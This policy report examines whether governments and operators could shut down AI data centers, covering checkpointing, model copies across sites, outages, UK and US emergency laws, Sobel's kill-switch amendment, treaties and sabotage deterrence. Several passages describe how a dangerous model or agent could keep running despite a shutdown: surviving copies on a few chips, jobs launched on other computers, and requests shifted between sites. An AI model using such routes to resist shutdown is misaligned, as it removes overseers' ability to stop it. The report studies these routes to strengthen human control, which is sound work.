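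An old rule of thumb in computing, which John Young published in 1974, gives the best time between checkpoints:

interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

Meta's run had an unexpected interruption about every 3.1 hours, or 11,100 seconds. If each save takes 2.5 seconds, the best interval between saves is therefore √(2 × 2.5 × 11,100), or about 236 seconds. A power cut comes on average halfway through an interval, so it would destroy about two minutes of work. If each save took five minutes, the best interval would be 43 minutes and the average loss about 22 minutes. In either case, the outage itself would usually delay the run much longer than redoing the lost work.

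Some operators are less prepared. At an industry discussion in January 2025, the organizers warned that a model can be lost if an entire site goes down (O'Neil (2025), in *Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments*). The participants, from ten organizations in finance, manufacturing, health care and data center rental, knew of no agreed method for deciding how often to save a model. Losing a model in a site outage would be a serious mistake for a leading AI company.

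The training run may be able to continue at other sites before the power returns. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that one run could use dozens of sites thousands of kilometers apart. Microsoft has already linked its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites so that they can share work. With a training method like Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, the remaining sites could keep training if one went offline.

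Finished models are even harder to stop, because companies already run copies of them in several places. Williams and colleagues moved 10 percent of live requests from an Oracle cluster in Virginia to a site in Illinois while the local utility in Virginia was short of power. Both sites held the same model, so only the requests had to move. Shifting requests this way helps the grid, but it would also undermine an order to shut down a single site.

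Real outages have gone less smoothly. On December 26, 2024, a power failure at a cloud company's data center disrupted ChatGPT and other OpenAI services. On many of them, more than 90 percent of requests failed. Most services recovered within four and a half hours, but ChatGPT took more than seven and a half. OpenAI kept copies of its databases around the world, but the cloud company had to switch to them by hand. One text-generation service was unaffected, which suggests that the loss of the databases was a bigger problem than a lack of AI chips.

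At Groq, a company that runs AI models for customers, a lightning strike caused cooling problems at one data center, and staff urgently powered down every server there. The system that assigns models to servers worldwide ran in that building. Moving it forced every model to restart, which degraded service around the world for about 16 minutes. An outage at one site can have unexpectedly wide effects, but they tend to be temporary.

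To keep the system from running anywhere, the authorities would need to shut down every site with a copy of the model and enough chips to run it, and keep those sites shut down. A model with a trillion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of 16 H100s, so one remaining copy could run on about 20 kilowatts of server power. Cutting power to the large data centers would still greatly reduce what the system could do, because one copy would do far less than millions of copies running there.

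An AI agent can also start work that continues outside the building after its power is cut. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* points out that an agent may already have started jobs on other computers or passed instructions to other services. Stopping those requires other measures, such as revoking the agent's passwords and freezing its queued tasks. Shutting off the power first could make this harder if records of the agent's actions were on the same servers.

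### Hospitals, banks and other users of the same building

The CME outage stopped trading in oil, gold and interest rates from Tokyo to London because one building lost its cooling. Hospitals are also vulnerable to cooling failures. During a heat wave in July 2022, cooling failed at both data centers of Guy's and St Thomas', a large hospital group in London. Doctors lost access to patient records and worked on paper, and full recovery took weeks.

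AI work often shares buildings with such services. A-Team Insight, which covers financial technology, warns that trading, settlement and risk systems could depend on a data center that the authorities want to shut down. Switching off only the dangerous job would do less harm, but the operator would need to know beforehand which servers the job used and what else depended on them. Otherwise, the authorities would have to choose between leaving the job running and disabling unrelated services.

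The largest AI campuses are simpler in this respect, because operators build each one around a single large cluster and fill it mostly with AI chips. But their AI services also have customers. On September 3, 2026, an outage at SpaceXAI's computing center in Memphis took its chatbot Grok offline for three and a half hours, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic's Claude had problems the same morning, but it is unclear whether the two were connected. SpaceXAI did not disclose the cause of the outage. As hospitals and banks come to rely on AI models, even a building with only AI chips will have users who cannot easily do without it.

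Operators could reduce this harm in advance by keeping critical services on separate circuits and testing their backup sites. CME's decision to stay in Aurora shows why the tests matter, because a backup site helps only if someone decides to use it in time.

### Power, cooling and water compared

The table compares ways a site could lose what it needs to run. The times are typical for the cases above and would vary from site to site.

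| What the site loses | When computing stops | How easily it can resume | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to selected servers, switched off by the operator | seconds to minutes | easily | small, if the operator knows what runs on them |
| Grid power, where the chips have no backup | almost at once | usually within hours | everyone who uses those servers; a sudden surplus on the grid |
| Grid power, where generators carry the full load | when the fuel runs out, often after days | easily | diesel exhaust for the neighbors; a sudden surplus on the grid |
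| Coolant | seconds to minutes | hours to days, with possible damage to chips | everything on the same cooling system |
| Water supply | hours or longer, and only at evaporative sites | easily, if the operator shuts down in time | possible damage if the site overheats |

If the operator cooperates, an orderly shutdown is clearly the best option. Staff can save data, warn other users and reduce the load at a pace the grid can handle. They can also switch off the generators, which no utility can do from outside. Inspectors could then confirm that no power was reaching the servers.

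Cutting off cooling is a poor way to control a data center, even though it works quickly. It can ruin expensive equipment, it affects every server on the same cooling system, and the CME case shows how hard cooling can be to restart. Cooling matters in an emergency mainly because a site on backup power still needs working pumps and chillers, so the site may stop before its fuel runs out.

Cutting off water is a slower and less reliable means of control. A 100-megawatt site with evaporative cooling takes in about 200 cubic meters an hour, so a 2,400-cubic-meter tank would last half a day. An interruption in the water supply would not affect Fairwater Atlanta for a long time, because it reuses the same cooling liquid for years.

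## Who may order a shutdown

The operator of a data center can switch it off at any time, but a government generally needs a law that allows it to force a shutdown. Lawmakers in Britain and the United States wrote the emergency laws below for power shortages, cyberattacks and civil emergencies. The last two rows show British proposals from 2026.

| Power | Who decides | Trigger | Who can receive an order | Appeal | Status |
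|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate Bill 6 (2025) | grid operator orders, utility disconnects | a power shortage that forces cuts | customers of 75 MW or more, connected after 2025 | only afterward | in force |
| US Federal Power Act, section 215A | president declares an emergency, energy secretary gives orders | a cyberattack or similar danger to the grid | owners, users and operators of critical grid equipment | only afterward | in force |
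| UK Civil Contingencies Act (2004) | ministers | an emergency that threatens serious harm | anyone | courts | in force |
| UK: Alex Sobel's amendment | a cabinet minister | catastrophic risk from an AI system in use | data centers | courts | the government opposes it |
| UK: directions about suppliers | a cabinet minister | a supplier's product endangers national security | providers of essential services | courts | part of a bill that is not yet law |

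### Powers written for the grid

Texas comes closest to having an off switch for data centers. Under Senate Bill 6, a utility that connects a customer of 75 megawatts or more must be able to cut off that customer when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders load shedding. The rule exempts some critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities. ERCOT can also tell large sites to switch to their backup generators before a shortage makes load shedding necessary. The law is meant to relieve the grid, so a site that switches to diesel complies even if its chips keep computing.

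ERCOT probably could not lawfully use this power against a dangerous AI system while the grid had enough electricity. An agency has only the powers a legislature gives it, and this one applies only during a shortage. Federal agencies face a similar limit. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the US Supreme Court held that they need clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, and closing the country's largest data centers would surely be such a decision.

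Section 215A of the Federal Power Act lets the president declare a grid security emergency if a malicious act using electronic communication threatens critical grid equipment. The energy secretary can then order emergency measures to protect the grid, without a hearing, for up to 15 days at a time. If an AI system attacked the grid, these measures would plausibly include disconnecting the data center running it. It is less clear whether a court would call the attack a "malicious act" if no human had intended it. The section would not cover a dangerous training run that did not threaten the grid.

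An official might order a shutdown unlawfully, and the operator might obey before a court could rule. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no authority to do so. An AI company could also refuse a shutdown order and wait for the courts, which would be a serious problem in an emergency that lasted hours.

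Scroxton (2026), in *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, reports that two congressmen introduced a bill in July that would give the federal government a more direct power, to shut down rogue AI models in an emergency. An order to shut down a model suits the problem better than an order to shut down a building, because companies run copies of the same model at many sites. An American law would also reach further than most other countries' laws, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American companies.

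### Sobel's amendment

In spring 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a fully drafted amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which extends cybersecurity rules to data centers and other companies. Eleven other MPs sponsored it: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, worked with Sobel on the proposal.

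UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the wording. The amendment would not create a shutdown power by itself. It would allow ministers to make regulations that do so, and a cabinet minister (the Secretary of State) could then order the shutdown of a data center or of an AI system that it runs. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

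- Something has compromised the security or operation of an important computer network.
- An AI system that a data center makes available to users caused this or contributed to it, on its own or under human direction.
- The result is a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

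Operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime, and ministers could then themselves close the premises or turn off the systems. These duties address the main weakness of cutting the grid connection, which is that generators can keep the data center running. An operator who has rehearsed a shutdown can switch off the generators too.

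The minister would have to explain an order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House, but the text gives Parliament no vote on the order and sets no expiry date. Operators could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation only if ministers had used their enforcement powers. An operator who obeyed the original order would probably have to rely on judicial review, the ordinary procedure for asking a court whether a minister acted lawfully.

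Sobel and ControlAI argue that Britain needs the power to order a shutdown for its own security. In ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, Sobel says that superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike, and that the country is badly unprepared. In Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, says that the UK is not truly sovereign over AI if it "can't pull the plug". Miotti says the UK could use the power to stop people who use British data centers for cyberattacks, and to intervene if someone is developing superintelligent AI on British soil.

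The amendment fits the first use much better than the second. It covers an AI system only if the system is available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A model still in training is available to neither, so a minister could not use the power to stop a dangerous training run, however much computing it used, and the amendment would not help to enforce a treaty that limits training. Superintelligent AI appears only in a separate duty to report every six months on possible causes of emergencies.

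### The government's refusal

The House of Commons considered the amendment with many others on June 16, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill went to the House of Lords without it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, called for a similar power there, arguing that regulators had no way to switch off a system that escaped control. He also wanted the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, to have powers to inspect companies and enforce standards.

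On September 11, the Cabinet Office rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" and said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd (2026), *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). It reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the same model was still available or was developed abroad (Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026)). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns about the dangers of advanced AI, understood the decision. He considers a switch in one country unworkable without the cooperation of AI companies and the operators of the rest of the infrastructure, according to Monitor's Slovenian report *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*.

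The government's argument is strong for a widely copied model, since 16 H100s can hold a copy of a very large one. It is weaker for an attack that depends on a particular British site's computing power, because shutting that site down would at least interrupt the attack. An hour's delay can help a hospital trying to disconnect its systems.

Britain's reliance on foreign companies also limits what a domestic switch could do. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) adds in its headline that British firms need to rely less on foreign technology. In the June debate, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, said that Amazon and Microsoft had 70 to 80 percent of the UK's public cloud market. She also pointed to the US government's recent decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The US government was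 thus able to take an AI model away from British users, while British ministers had no comparable control over the servers that ran it.

### What British ministers could order instead

According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government proposed its own AI clause on October 19 to help it learn how cybersecurity incidents involving AI happen and prevent repeats. Detailed rules would follow consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and penalize those that refuse. These powers could help ministers recognize a dangerous system, but Smith doesn't mention a power to shut one down.

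Smith objects that the clause arrived so late that Parliament had perhaps one day to examine it. She also worries that more regulation will delay British access to the best models, citing research from the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the US.

Another part of the bill comes closer to a shutdown power, though it was not written for AI emergencies. Government amendments in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let a minister give orders to a provider of essential services if a product from a supplier anywhere in the world puts national security at risk. The minister could forbid the provider to use the product, or require it to remove or disable equipment. A minister could therefore order a British power company to stop using an American AI model, but the model would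 keep running in the United States. On a broad reading, the minister could also order a British data center to disable its foreign-made chips.

The minister would have to find the order necessary and proportionate, and would normally have to consult both companies first. The order would also have to allow a reasonable time for compliance, so it could be too slow for an attack in progress. Lord Clement-Jones proposed that companies penalized for disobeying should be able to appeal to a tribunal, which, unlike a court in a judicial review, could reconsider the whole decision.

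None of this is in force yet. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on November 24, and the Lords are due to return to it on December 7 (Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026)). On November 30, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to pass the bill and called for an international agreement on AI safety, which he hopes to reach during Britain's presidency of the G20 next year. One aim of the agreement is to ensure people can tell when AI is going wrong "and step in" (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). That aim is consistent with the September refusal, since other countries would have to step in too.

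Until the bill passes, the Civil Contingencies Act is probably the most useful law for a British government facing an AI emergency. It allows ministers to make temporary emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or if war or terrorism threatens national security. Disruption of energy supplies, communications or health services can qualify. The regulations must be urgently needed and proportionate, and existing laws must be inadequate or too slow. They lapse after 30 days at most, or within seven days of reaching Parliament if both Houses have not approved them. A government could probably use them to close a data center. But no government has used this part of the act, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so officials would be trying it for the first time during an emergency.

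### Closing a site in another country

A government can use all of these powers only within its own borders or through companies based there. The substation, the generators and the staff who know how to operate them are on the host country's territory, and a foreign government has no legal authority over them. It can still put pressure on the site by ordering its own companies to withdraw their services or spare parts, and a neighbor that exports electricity can stop selling it. A state-run site with its own power plant and a stock of spare chips could withstand such pressure for a long time.

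The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions that every member state must carry out, including cutting off trade and communications. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The Council could therefore help stop a banned project in a smaller country that no permanent member protects, but not one in the United States or China, whose compliance matters most.

Under a treaty, governments consent to shutdowns in advance. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each government would close banned sites on its territory and let inspectors confirm the closures. If a government refused, the other members would normally start with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, the draft authorizes "protective actions", which can include cyber operations and military force against AI hardware. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and the other members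 would agree not to retaliate.

The draft also allows protective actions against countries that never joined, on the grounds that superintelligent AI anywhere would threaten everyone and that states have a right to defend themselves. This reading of international law is contentious because the UN Charter allows force only in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval, and a training run is not obviously an armed attack. Members could promise each other not to retaliate, but a country outside the agreement would not have promised this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

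### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists expect states to threaten each other's AI projects without any treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

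Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reason that a state with far better AI than its rivals could dominate them, or could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore rather sabotage the project than let it succeed. Large data centers are much easier to disrupt than to protect, so the threat is credible, and a state that expects sabotage has little reason to race ahead. Rivals could escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states should make these steps clear to each other in advance, build data centers far from cities and eventually agree on inspections.

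This strategy depends on detection at least as much as a treaty does, because a state cannot deter a project it does not know about. Such a project may now fit into a site barely large enough for satellites to find, and power use alone would not reveal its purpose. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an obvious attack, whereas a state using this strategy would have to strike first on uncertain intelligence. The strike might only delay a project that had copies of its model elsewhere.

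Accidents increase the danger of escalation. During a confrontation over AI, a government might mistake an accident like the July 2026 power line failure in Virginia for sabotage and retaliate before engineers found the cause. Supporters of deterrence reply that rivals will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects anyway, so clear rules and direct communication would make mistakes less likely. This is a better argument for hotlines and transparency than for relying on the threat of sabotage.

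States may also attack data centers for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that the sites may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. The victim might not know whether the attacker wanted to stop a dangerous model or damage the victim's economy, and the two motives require different responses. An attack on an American company's data center in a third country would also involve the host country, which might have had no say over how the chips were used.

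### False alarms, abuse and lack of practice

A sensible shutdown rule will produce many false alarms. If a shutdown costs £100 million and would certainly prevent a disaster costing £10 billion, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 percent. If a minister acted each time the chance was 2 percent, about 49 out of 50 shutdowns would prove unnecessary, though each was reasonable when ordered. Companies and voters might lose patience after far fewer than 50. Supporters can answer that a narrow order is cheaper, and Sobel's amendment allows a minister to stop one AI system and leave the rest of the building running. The possibility of compensation would also make operators less likely to resist.

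Governments could also abuse the power. The digital rights group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many of them during protests, elections or conflicts. A data center may host newspapers and opposition parties as well as AI. Sobel's amendment defines an AI system so broadly that it covers most software that makes predictions or recommendations, so the main limit on the power's use is the requirement of a catastrophic risk. The amendment also provides for a report to Parliament and a role for the High Court, but a short expiry date like those in the Civil Contingencies Act and Section 215A would be a stronger safeguard.

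The equipment for an emergency shutdown could become a target. In the debate that included Sobel's amendment, several MPs warned that hostile states could disable British infrastructure through switches hidden in imported devices. One recalled that Norway and Denmark had found such switches in hundreds of buses from China. A remote control that let a minister turn off every large data center would also attract attackers, but the amendment does not require one. A minister could give the order over a secure line, and staff at the site could verify it and then carry it out by hand.

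Completely shutting down a large AI data center, including its generators, would take time and would work only if the staff had practiced. There is no public record of any government rehearsing such a shutdown. A first exercise could take place while a new site is being tested, before it has customers, and would show how long the process takes and which steps fail.
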